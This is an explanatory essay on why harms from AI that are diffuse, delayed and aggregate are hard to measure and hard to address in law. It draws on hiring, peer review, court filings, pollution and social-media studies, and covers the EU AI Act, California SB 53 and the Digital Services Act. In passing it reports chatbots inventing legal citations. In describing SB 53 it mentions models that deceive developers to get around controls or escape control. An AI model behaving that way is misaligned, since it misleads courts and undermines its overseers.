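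A strong applicant could not prove from her own record that she had lost anything. Suppose she used to win 3 percent of the jobs she applied for, and that rate fell by 19 percent, to 2.43 percent. For every 1,000 applications from people like her, employers would reject about 976 instead of 970, so the loss of the signal would account for fewer than one rejection in a hundred. By the usual sample-size formula, she would need about 12,800 applications before the change and as many after it to detect the difference. Workers who applied more than once before ChatGPT came out submitted about 28 applications on average.

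Writing her own applications couldn't protect her either, because employers can't tell that she wrote them and trust hers less too, which is a form of interference. She also couldn't name the person who took her place, because she would have to know whom each employer would have chosen from dozens of applicants if their applications had still been informative.

### AI-written reviews and invented cases

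Academic journals also depend on writing that used to take effort. Before a journal publishes a paper, other researchers review it and advise the editor whether to accept it. Counting the reviews that show signs of AI writing would measure only a symptom. One reviewer may use a chatbot to tidy the English in a careful report, and another may use it to review a paper she hasn't read. Both reviews would count as AI-written, but only the second makes the journal's decisions less reliable.

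Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 200 are sound. Its reviewers accept 80 percent of the sound papers and 10 percent of the others, so it publishes 160 sound papers and 80 unsound ones. If careless use of AI changes those rates to 70 and 15 percent, it publishes 140 sound papers and 120 unsound ones. The total rises only from 240 to 260, but the proportion of sound papers falls from two thirds to just over half. The journal's statistics wouldn't show this, because they don't record which papers are sound. Researchers who relied on the unsound papers could waste months, probably without finding out why.

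Conferences can test the consistency of peer review by having two separate panels judge the same papers. The machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS did this with 166 submissions in 2014, and the panels disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. But if both panels relied on the same chatbot, they might agree more often and still make more mistakes.

Invented citations in court filings are easier to count, because a court can check whether a cited case exists. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and other courts have since caught similar filings. The count leaves out false citations that nobody catches, which are more dangerous because they can mislead the court, while those a judge catches only waste time.

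The number of briefs caught citing invented cases can rise while the danger falls. Suppose lawyers file 100 such briefs in one year and courts catch half of them. The next year lawyers file 120, and courts catch 90 percent. The number caught rises from 50 to 108, but the number missed falls from 50 to 12. Even those 12 may not change a judgment, since a judge might have reached the same decision without the false case.

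A chatbot can also cite a real case for a point the case didn't decide, and someone has to read the case to notice. Hartzog and Silbey worry more about judges handing their decisions to AI. No person would then have weighed the reasons for a sentence or ruling, even if every citation in it were genuine.

### Trust, reversals and delays

Falls in public trust recorded by surveys are hard to attribute to AI because, as Horwitz notes, trust in institutions had already been falling for years. Suppose trust in the courts fell from 50 to 40 percent in the ten years to 2022, and then to 34 percent by 2026. If the old trend of one point a year would have continued without AI, trust would have reached 36 percent, and AI could explain at most two of the six points lost since 2022. If the decline would otherwise have stopped, AI could explain all six. A political scandal could also explain any part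 of the fall.

Trust is also different from reliability. People may lose trust in a court because journalists have exposed mistakes it has always made, or keep trusting one that has become less reliable.

The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is closer to a measure of error, but it depends on who appeals. Suppose 100 people appeal in a year and 20 win. AI then makes appeals easier to write, and another 100 people with mostly weak cases appeal, of whom 5 win. The reversal rate falls from 20 to 12.5 percent, although the original judgments are no better and the appeal court has corrected 25 of them instead of 20. The rate could also stay flat while both courts got worse, if their judges came to rely on the same tools and missed the same errors.

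Delays are equally ambiguous. A longer queue at a court might mean that pointless AI-written claims are slowing it down, or that people who once couldn't afford to sue now can.

Institutions also produce many of these statistics themselves and can change the standards behind them. A university that lowers its pass mark can report a steady pass rate while its students learn less. Employers who have become used to mediocre work may still rate it highly. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a related problem inside companies, where plausible AI output hides a loss of expertise from managers. The paper contains no new data.

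### Wider access and new ways to check

AI can also make institutions more useful to people they used to exclude. According to Jotwell, Perlman argues that someone who can't afford a lawyer should compare AI's imperfect help with no help, not with a competent lawyer's. This seems right for that person, but the comparison leaves out how courts would be affected if millions of people used AI this way.

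Suppose a court hears 10,000 cases a year and AI-written filings lower its accuracy from 95 to 94 percent, adding 100 wrong judgments. But AI also helps 500 people with good claims to sue when they would otherwise have given up, and 470 of them win. The court's error rate would show only the harm, while individual outcome measurement would show mainly the benefit. Each of the 470 can explain that they couldn't afford a lawyer and would not have sued without AI, but nobody can tell which of the people the court wronged would have received a correct judgment without AI-written filings.

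Freelancer.com also shows some signs of wider access. The share of applications from workers who had never won a job there rose from 12.5 to 20.7 percent after ChatGPT came out, though this doesn't show that more of them got work. Good programmers who write poor English would probably not have won many jobs by using AI to polish their English, because before ChatGPT, employers put no measurable value on generic qualities such as clear English and a professional tone once they took account of how well an application was tailored.

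Galdin and Silbert think AI's effect on hiring depends on what the writer is trying to do. AI undermines a signal when applicants use it to persuade an employer that they are better than their rivals. It could improve hiring when people use it to inform each other, for instance when employers describe a job more fully or workers explain what kind of work they want. This is more likely where jobs are plentiful and applicants have less reason to exaggerate.

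Institutions can also adapt. Hartzog and Silbey mention that when legal database companies offered law schools cheap access on condition that they train students on their products, the schools built free databases of their own. Employers on Freelancer.com adapted within months. Before ChatGPT, applications that scored three points higher were 30 to 40 percent more likely to be hired, but soon after the site introduced its AI tool, they were about 10 percent more likely. Giving applications less weight protected employers from being impressed by AI writing, but it didn't give them another way to find good workers. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening methods that applicants can't game with AI, or short trial contracts that let employers judge people by their work. Trial contracts would probably reveal more about ability than written applications did, but they take hours of work that someone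 has to pay for, instead of a minute and a half.

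## Measuring a harm without finding its victims

A harm can be measured even when nobody can name its victims, such as the programmers who lost work because employers stopped trusting applications. Public health agencies estimate the number of deaths from air pollution every year, although nobody can name most of the people it kills. This is the strongest reply to the claim that diffuse, delayed and aggregate harms escape measurement. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight deaths worldwide.

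Such figures come from population methods, which estimate harm to a group without identifying the victims. These methods still judge pollution by its effects on people, but they don't require a record of any particular person's injury.

### Deaths from dirty air

Most deaths from outdoor pollution come from PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has software that estimates how many deaths a fall in PM2.5 would prevent, and EPA's *BenMAP User Manual* (2026) gives the usual formula:

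prevented deaths = Y₀ × (1 − e^(−β × Δx)) × population

Y₀ is the share of the population that dies each year from any cause, Δx is the fall in pollution, and β describes how steeply the risk of death rises with pollution. COMEAP, a committee that advises the UK government, recommends in its *Statement on quantifying mortality associated with long-term exposure to PM2.5* assuming that mortality is 8 percent higher for every extra 10 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 9 percent). That makes β equal to ln(1.08) ÷ 10, or about 0.0077.

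Suppose 10,000 of a city's million residents die each year, and a new rule lowers PM2.5 from 10 to 5 micrograms. The rule then prevents

0.01 × (1 − e^(−0.0077 × 5)) × 1,000,000 ≈ 380 deaths a year.

The bracketed part of the formula is the excess fraction, here about 4 percent. The confidence interval is 290 to 420. An average resident's risk of dying that year falls from 1 percent to 0.96 percent, a change neither she nor her doctor could notice.

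Population and death rates are easy to look up, so the hard part is estimating β. Researchers do this by following people in dirtier and cleaner places for years and adjusting for other differences between them. *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population* (2017), for example, covered 60.9 million Americans aged 65 or older and 460 million person-years, and estimated each person's exposure from their ZIP code. Researchers can check these comparisons against sudden changes in pollution. Deaths in Utah Valley fell by about 3 percent during a 13-month strike at a steel mill, and deaths in Dublin fell by 8 percent after a ban on coal sales.

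The shape of the curve matters most where the air is already fairly clean. If PM2.5 did no harm below 8 micrograms, only the fall from 10 to 8 would count, and the estimate for the city would drop from 380 to about 150. COMEAP advises against assuming a cut-off like this. It has also considered whether each microgram does more harm at low levels, but in 2022 it judged the evidence too weak to change its advice. The European Environment Agency's *Air pollution and impacts on human health* identifies these curves as the main source of uncertainty in its estimates.

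The total also depends on the counterfactual. The European Environment Agency (2025) estimated that the EU had 182,000 preventable deaths from PM2.5 in 2023 by comparing actual air with air that met the World Health Organization's guideline, which still allows some particles. The Health Effects Institute warns that its totals change from one edition to the next because its methods improve.

Even a perfect total would not show how many people pollution harms. COMEAP acknowledged in *Mortality effects of long-term exposure to air pollution in the UK* (2010) that nobody knows how the effects are distributed among individuals. According to the trade news site edie, the committee estimated that the UK lost 340,000 years of life to pollution in 2008, equivalent to 29,000 deaths at about 12 years each. But the committee thought pollution had probably contributed, along with other factors, to around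 200,000 early deaths, which would be 1.7 years each. Greenland and Robins described the same problem with the irradiated soldiers. Air quality policy has managed without solving it, because life-years are enough to decide whether a filter is worth its cost.

Governments can still set such estimates aside. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone, on the grounds that its past methods had given the public "false precision and confidence" (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency still considers the effects on health. The estimates are uncertain, but leaving a benefit out of a cost–benefit calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

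### 824 million IQ points

Researchers can sometimes measure a delayed harm long after the exposure, as they did with leaded petrol. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated how much IQ Americans alive in 2015 had lost to lead as children. Government health surveys had measured lead in the blood of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. There were no national measurements for 1940 to 1975, so the researchers estimated blood lead in those years from petrol sales records, using the relationship between leaded petrol use and blood lead from 1976 to 1993.

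Next they sorted people into seven bands by childhood blood lead level and multiplied the number in each band by the IQ loss expected at that level. They took the expected losses from earlier research on children in several countries. The expected losses totaled 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970.

McFarland and colleagues give the total as 824,097,690, which is far more precise than their method allows. If paint or pipes contributed more lead in the 1940s than in the 1970s, for instance, their figures for the oldest people would be too low. But the average loss would still matter unless their estimate of it were wrong by a very large factor.

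Most of the loss was diffuse. The 4.7 million people in the highest band lost about 7.4 points each, or 35 million points together, which was 4 percent of the total. Nearly all the rest came from people with less lead in their blood, as Rose would have predicted. The same researchers later applied the method to mental health, and one of them, Aaron Reuben, said in Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) that for most people the effect would have been "like a low-grade fever".

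These precedents show that researchers can measure a harm without identifying its victims. But they depended on a curve linking exposure to harm, and nobody has one for ten years of chatbot use. To estimate one, researchers need some people or places to have been exposed to more AI than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

### Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges

Facebook provided that kind of variation by accident. It started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other American colleges a few at a time, until anyone could join in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

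They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares changes rather than levels. Suppose depression rises from 25 to 28 percent at a college that gets Facebook between two surveys, and from 24 to 25 percent at one that doesn't. The estimated effect is

(28 − 25) − (25 − 24) = 2 percentage points.

The design assumes that depression would have changed by the same amount at both colleges without Facebook. It allows for the colleges' different starting levels and for anything else that made students everywhere more depressed. The researchers relaxed the assumption by letting early and late colleges follow different long-run trends, and by comparing students at the same college who had had Facebook for different lengths of time.

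Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and his co-authors estimate that this is about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job, or two more depressed students in every hundred. At a college with 10,000 students, that would be 200 people, but no one could tell from the survey which students they were.

Because everyone at a college got access to Facebook at the same time, the comparison also covers students who never joined but felt left out by classmates who did. The design therefore measures interference between students at the same college, but it can't measure effects that reach every college at once, such as a change in national politics. It can follow delayed harm only until the last college gets the product, because no college without it is then left for comparison. Here that allowed up to two and a half years of exposure,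 and the effect seemed to grow with time.

ChatGPT, by contrast, opened to most of the world on a single day. Schools and employers introduce AI tools at different times, but people already use chatbots on their own. If 40 percent of a company's staff use one and an official licence raises that to 70 percent, a comparison of early and late companies measures the effect of a 30-point rise in use, which is less than a third of the effect of going from no staff using one to all staff using one.

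### Four days without ChatGPT in Italy

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in Austria, France and Spain. It used daily records for over 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where people store and share code, covering four working days before the ban and four after it.

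After Italy banned ChatGPT, experienced programmers there did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their output rose. This suggests that ChatGPT had been slowing them down, perhaps because they couldn't spot its mistakes. Equally, some of them may have spent those days finishing work they already understood.

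A ban affects only people who were using the tool and can't get round it. Guides to getting round the ban appeared online, and Copilot, Claude and Bard remained available. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), noted that there was no reliable data on how widely people used ChatGPT. If only one Italian programmer in ten really lost access, the effect on those who did would be ten times the measured average.

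The larger limitation is that taking a tool away doesn't recreate a world in which it never existed. A fall in output during a ban could mean that people had lost skill, or only that they no longer had a useful tool. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they also know how people performed before they had the tool, as they did in the study of customer support staff during outages. Four days is also too short to reveal a delayed harm, or for public forums to recover from years of neglect.

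### Paying people to stop

Researchers can create the variation themselves by paying a random sample of users to give a product up. Braghieri and colleagues discuss three experiments in which researchers paid people to cut their use of social media for one to 12 weeks. All three found that using social media lowered reported well-being.

Random assignment makes paid deactivation the best of these designs for ruling out other causes, but participants know they have stopped using the platform, and the payment may cheer them up. They are also a selected group. In one experiment, the main sample included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would give it up for a month for $102, which left out anyone who found it indispensable.

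Giving up Facebook while everyone else still makes plans there also differs from living in a place without it. Studies that pay people to deactivate their accounts therefore can't detect aggregate harm, and because they last only a few weeks, they are too short to detect most delayed harms. The trial in which ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI has both limitations.

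### Randomising whole schools

If people affect each other mostly within a group, researchers can assign whole groups to treatment or control. In the late 1990s the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied a programme that phased in deworming drugs across 75 Kenyan primary schools. Untreated pupils at the treated schools also had fewer worms, because their classmates had stopped spreading them. A trial that randomised pupils within each school would have underestimated the benefit, as vaccine trials can. Other researchers later disputed some of the results, particularly for neighbouring schools.

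The same design could test AI tutors by giving them to every pupil in some schools and none in others, then measuring how much all pupils learn, including those who don't use the tutor. A freelancing website could introduce an AI application writer in half its job categories and compare how well employers choose applicants in each half. Randomising individual applicants would miss the harm to honest applicants whom employers no longer trust.

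Assigning groups requires many more people, because members of a group resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups rather than within them. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations normally needs about 1,600 people in each arm. With schools of 100 pupils and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is nearly 6, so the trial would need about 9,500 pupils, or 95 schools, in each arm. That is expensive but feasible. It would still miss any harm that crosses from school to school, and pupils at schools without the tutor can use a chatbot at home.

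### Testing people with the tool switched off

A hospital can check whether its doctors are losing skill by testing them without AI before it introduces the tool and at regular intervals afterwards. The closest existing example is the Japanese colonoscopy study, which recorded doctors' unaided performance over three years.

No single test result would need to be reliable. Suppose each doctor's score varies by about 10 points from day to day, and AI lowers everyone's skill by 2 points over two years. One doctor's scores couldn't reveal that loss. But if 400 doctors take the test twice, two years apart, chance typically moves their average change by only about 0.7 points, so the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss, which is the usual target.

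The tests would have to be equally hard each time, and some doctors should start using the tool later than others, so that its effects can be separated from those of practice and age. A doctor who knows she is being tested may also concentrate harder than usual, which would hide a loss of effort but not a loss of ability. Repeated testing is the best way to detect delayed loss of skill, but it can't show whether a profession has stopped producing shared knowledge.

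| Design | Diffuse harm | Delayed harm | Aggregate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered introduction | Yes, with large surveys | Until the last group gets the product | Within each group |
| Sudden withdrawal | Yes, if many people lose access | No | Only if it reverses quickly |
| Paid deactivation | Yes, with thousands of people | No | No |
| Randomising whole groups | Yes, with many groups | While comparison groups go without | Within each group |
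| Repeated unaided testing | Yes, on average | Yes, while testing continues | No |

None of the five detects a harm that is diffuse, delayed and aggregate across a whole country, such as a slow loss of trust in the courts.

### What general-purpose AI lacks

All these designs need some people to have more exposure than others. This is still partly true in 2026, because some people barely use AI, and schools and firms differ in when they adopt it and for what. But many of those differences are choices, which brings back the problem that lonely people seek out chatbots. Even people who never open a chatbot read text that AI wrote and compete with applicants who use it, so perhaps almost no one has zero exposure.

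Researchers also need an outcome that someone defined and measured before the change. Braghieri and his co-authors had a baseline because the student health survey was running before Facebook existed. Similar surveys can supply one for depression and loneliness today. Baselines for skills and shared knowledge are mostly missing. Colonoscopy is an exception because clinics already recorded how often doctors found adenomas. If researchers don't choose an outcome in advance, they can also look through dozens of measures and report whichever one changed.

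A third condition is that the exposure stays roughly the same. Ten micrograms of lead in a child's blood meant the same thing in 1976 as in 2016, but an hour with a chatbot in 2023 is very different from one in 2026. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that recommends environmental health regulation as a model for AI, concedes that this is a weakness of the analogy, since minor tweaks can change how safe a model is. Researchers can respond by estimating the effect of having access to AI over several years, regardless of version. This is worth measuring because it could reveal past harm, but it wouldn't tell us much about the next model. General-purpose AI meets this condition least well, and more data won't fix that.

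ChatGPT is less than four years old, so a harm that takes ten years to appear can't have shown up yet. The lead estimate came out in 2022, when exposure had almost ended. About 1 percent of American children born between 2011 and 2015 had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre, compared with nearly all of those born in the early 1970s.

### Who holds the data

Researchers could study air pollution without permission from polluters because they could estimate exposure from monitors and models and count deaths in public insurance records. Kreitmeir and Raschky could similarly use activity on public GitHub projects, which anyone can see. But conversations with chatbots are private, and usually only the companies know who uses the chatbots, how much and for what.

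Outsiders can get some of this data. Volunteers can share their chat histories, as 326 people did in the ChatGPT deactivation trial, though they may differ from people who won't. Academics can work with a developer, as MIT's researchers did with OpenAI, but then the company has a say in what they study. Anthropic's pilot programme is a start, but it can't replace general access because it involves only three institutions studying one company's product.

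The EU has gone furthest towards making researchers' access to company data a right. Since October 2025, its Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks, including risks to mental health. Lawmakers wrote the rules with services like Facebook and Google in mind, and the rules apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large online platform or search engine.

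Besides usage data, researchers would need to know what happened to the same people afterward. OpenAI knows how many hours someone spent talking to ChatGPT, but if she later became depressed, that may appear only in her medical records, which may not mention ChatGPT. Researchers would have to link the two records, with her consent or strong protection for her privacy. Without this link, they are mostly limited to small studies of volunteers.

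Another risk of leaving the evidence with companies is that they may suppress it. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, DuPont's toxicologists noticed around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed its evidence of harm, and public research took decades to catch up. There is no sign that an AI company has hidden anything comparable, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

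### The argument over social media and teenagers

Social media is much older than chatbots and has been studied far more, but researchers still disagree about what it does to adolescents. They agree that young people's mental health worsened in the United States, but disagree about how much of the decline social media caused. Braghieri and his co-authors cite an 83 percent rise between 2008 and 2018 in the number of 18- to 23-year-olds who reported a major depressive episode in the past year.

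The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge think social media has done teenagers a great deal of harm. They point out that depression among teenagers, especially girls, began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, just as smartphones and social media became part of everyday life, and that several other countries saw similar rises. They also note that heavy users are more depressed than light users and that some experiments find people feel better when they cut down. Haidt also argues that the damage is partly collective. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may be worse off because her friends are still there, so experiments on individuals will understate the benefit of them all leaving.

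Psychologists including Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski find this unconvincing. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Even that association may not be causal, because unhappy teenagers may go online more. Other things changed in the same years, including how doctors screened for depression, and the trend looks different in some countries where teenagers use social media just as much. Experiments have also produced conflicting results, and most lasted only a few weeks.

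The 0.4 percent is weaker evidence against harm than it sounds. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If that correlation were entirely causal, someone whose use was two standard deviations above another person's would be about 0.13 standard deviations worse off. If a whole population became that much worse off, the number of severe cases would rise by about a third. But the sceptics are right that nobody can assume the correlation is causal, and that phones and depression rising together is poor evidence by itself.

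The Facebook study supports Haidt and Twenge to some extent, because it measures the effect on whole communities and doesn't rely on people's choices about how much to use. Under strong assumptions, Braghieri and his colleagues calculate that Facebook could explain about 24 percent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, which would leave about three quarters to other causes. A sceptic can also reply that Facebook in 2004 had few of the features people now worry about, and that findings about college students may not apply to 13-year-old girls. Braghieri and his colleagues give similar warnings.

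Social media has probably harmed some young people, but it is much less certain that it is the main reason for the rise in depression. The two sides still disagree partly because they rely on studies that measure different things. The correlation across individuals, the effect of quitting alone for a month, and the effect of a product's arrival in a whole community can differ even when each is measured correctly.

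Most of the conditions for measuring the effect also disappeared early. Nearly every teenager had a phone before researchers had agreed on what to measure, the apps kept changing, and the companies kept most of the data. The dates of Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges are valuable because nobody can repeat that rollout, but the study that used them appeared 16 years after Facebook had opened to everyone. Some schools and employers are still deciding when to introduce AI. If they survey people beforehand, stagger the introduction and record the dates, researchers could run a similar comparison within a few years.

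## Laws that wait for a measurable injury

A regulator could not have used the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges to identify any one student whom Facebook had made depressed. A law that applies only when someone can identify an injured person would not let the regulator act on a harm like this, however good the statistics are.

Suppose 10 percent of a country's 50 million adults would be depressed in a given year without chatbots, and chatbots raise that to 10.5 percent. That means 250,000 extra cases out of 5.25 million, or one case in 21. Several laws on AI harm would not apply even if population studies had established the number and the cause beyond dispute.

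### What counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the definition. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

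- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The draft counts a psychological disease as serious harm if it impairs day-to-day functioning, so depression can qualify. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a copy of the legal text, the provider must report an incident if there is a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused it, even without proof. The provider normally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident to report it.

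The 250,000 extra cases would probably still not count. Under the draft, an incident caused a harm if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have. On these figures, the chance that any one patient's depression would not have occurred without chatbots is about one in 21. It is also hard to identify an incident, because the draft describes incidents as unplanned deviations in performance, and these chatbots worked as their designers intended. The Act refers to "a person's health", and the draft's medical examples involve individual patients, such as one whose doctor relied on a wrong analysis of a scan. This wording weakens an argument a lawyer could make, that the harm is the whole rise in depression, which certainly would not have happened without chatbots.

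The Act does recognise some harms to groups. A recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity can be a serious incident even if nobody has identified a rejected applicant who would have got the job. The Act also has a category called "widespread infringement", for breaches of EU law that harm the "collective interests of individuals" in several member states. The Commission's examples of these interests include public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. The rise in depression would seem to fit this category if the chatbots broke an EU law, but the draft says a widespread infringement triggers the reporting duty only if it is also a serious incident. The depression case would therefore not trigger the duty, for the same reasons as before.

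Most chatbots aren't high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but that duty wouldn't cover a slow rise in depression if such a rise doesn't count as an incident. The reporting duty for high-risk systems hasn't started yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives starting dates of December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The page still lists the guidance as a draft, so the Commission could change the wording.

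### Fifty people in a single incident

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of the largest AI models (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

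A rise of 250,000 cases is 5,000 times the threshold of 50 people, but it doesn't count as a catastrophic risk because it doesn't come from a single incident and the chatbots have done none of the three things. A larger rise wouldn't count either, for the same reasons.

Some thinly spread harms could qualify. If a model acting alone stole $100 from each of 20 million bank accounts, the total would be $2 billion. The law doesn't define "incident", so a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 20 million.

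SB 53 applies before anyone is hurt. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and any developer covered by the law must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The law misses the rise in depression because it deliberately focuses on catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, contrasts this focus with more immediate risks such as bias and misinformation. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to three of the law's definitions each year, but catastrophic risk isn't one of them, so that definition is unlikely to widen by itself.

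### More likely than not

Someone who thinks a chatbot made her depressed could also sue. In most civil cases she would have to show a probability above 50 percent that it was the cause. When the main evidence is statistical, some courts require it to show that the exposure more than doubled the risk, because more than half of the cases among exposed people are then in excess of the number expected without the exposure. In 1995, for example, an American federal appeals court required families who blamed birth defects on the morning-sickness drug Bendectin to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

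But the excess fraction is only a lower limit on the probability of causation, so it may be more likely than not that a claimant was harmed even if they can't show that the rate doubled. The rule also works badly for large groups. The table assumes that each case of depression is worth $100,000 in damages and that courts have no evidence except the rates.

| Depression rate with chatbots | Cases | Extra cases | Chance that a given case is extra | Total damages if "more likely than not" | Total damages in proportion to that chance |
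|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 5.25 million | 250,000 | 5% | $0 | $25 billion |
| 15% | 7.5 million | 2.5 million | 33% | $0 | $250 billion |
| 21% | 10.5 million | 5.5 million | 52% | $1,050 billion | $550 billion |

A company could cause 2.5 million cases and pay nothing, but if it caused 5.5 million, it would have to pay for almost 11 million.

The last column resembles what some courts do in loss-of-chance cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent. Because he would probably have died anyway, his family would have received nothing under the usual rule, but the Washington Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. Many American courts have since awarded damages in proportion to the chance a patient lost. Britain's House of Lords refused in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where the chance of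 survival had fallen from 42 to 25 percent.

If courts applied the same idea to the original example, each of the 5.25 million patients would get about $4,760. The total would be right, but 20 of every 21 patients would receive money for an illness they would have had anyway. Few people would sue individually for that amount, and courts have mostly limited loss of chance to medical negligence.

Market-share liability deals with a different gap in the evidence. Doctors gave the drug DES to pregnant women for decades before it turned out to cause a rare cancer in some of their daughters. By then the daughters often couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, with each liable for its own share of the damages. The approach worked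 because the cancer was so rare without DES that the drug was almost certainly the cause. A chatbot user can identify the company from her account, but nothing about her depression shows that a chatbot caused it.

### Lawsuits over social media and chatbots

Even so, some people have won or settled claims that a digital product damaged their mental health. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman, in the first of thousands of such cases to reach trial (The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026)). Meta had lost another trial in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). In June, a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and both companies have said they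 will appeal.

The next trial was to test the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B. K.D.B., who is 18, says she started using YouTube at three and other platforms at about nine, and that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll made her a compulsive user. TikTok, YouTube and then Meta settled with both teenagers, so by the end of October only Snap was still expected to go to trial. The companies deny designing their products to addict young people. Morris, citing Bloomberg, reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that about 9,800 cases were still pending against the four companies.

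Suits over chatbots are newer, but the best-known ones look similar. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI denies responsibility.

These cases have named plaintiffs because a private claim is about whether the defendant harmed a particular person. The jury can therefore consider much more than a rate, including when she started using the product, what her doctors wrote and what else was going wrong in her life. In a chatbot case, jurors can also read the conversations. Such evidence could raise the probability of causation for one patient from one in 21 to well over half. Lawyers also have good reason to choose clients with severe injuries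 and heavy use. Someone whose mood is slightly worse has no such evidence, and she would spend more on a lawyer than she could hope to win.

But the largest settlement went to plaintiffs who had not been injured in this way. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly every American state and territory a total of up to $18 billion over harm to teenagers, and to change Instagram and Facebook. State attorneys general can sue over a company's conduct without first identifying a particular child it harmed. Morris reports that $5.3 billion of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube making similar agreements, and that Florida rejected the deal as too small.

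The pending cases also include an estimated 2,000 from school districts. A district that blames social media for the cost of hiring more counsellors can show that cost in its own accounts, without knowing which pupils would otherwise have been well. But it still needs to know what it would have spent without social media, which is the same missing counterfactual on a larger scale.

So American law can respond to a harm across a population, but slowly. Meta's settlement with the states came 22 years after Facebook started, and a settlement isn't a finding that the company harmed anyone.

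### Rules that need no victim

The EU's Digital Services Act applies whether or not anyone has been injured. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, civic discourse and mental well-being, and take steps to reduce them. If a chatbot came under these rules, its provider would have to consider whether it might be making users depressed, even if no one had shown that it was.

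The TikTok Lite case shows that a regulator can get a feature withdrawn without proving that it addicted any particular user. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over the app, which rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission was concerned that TikTok had launched it without properly assessing whether it was addictive, especially for children. Less than four months later, TikTok committed to permanently withdrawing the rewards programme from the EU.

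*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, finds a gap in EU law. One recommendation from an algorithm harms nobody, but millions that push people in the same direction might, even if each is legal. The analysis divides the possible effects into informational, cognitive and behavioural risks. Its author, Heidi Lund, says in an interview about the analysis that these effects don't fit EU regulation because it focuses on "individual harm, identifiable incidents, and clear causality".

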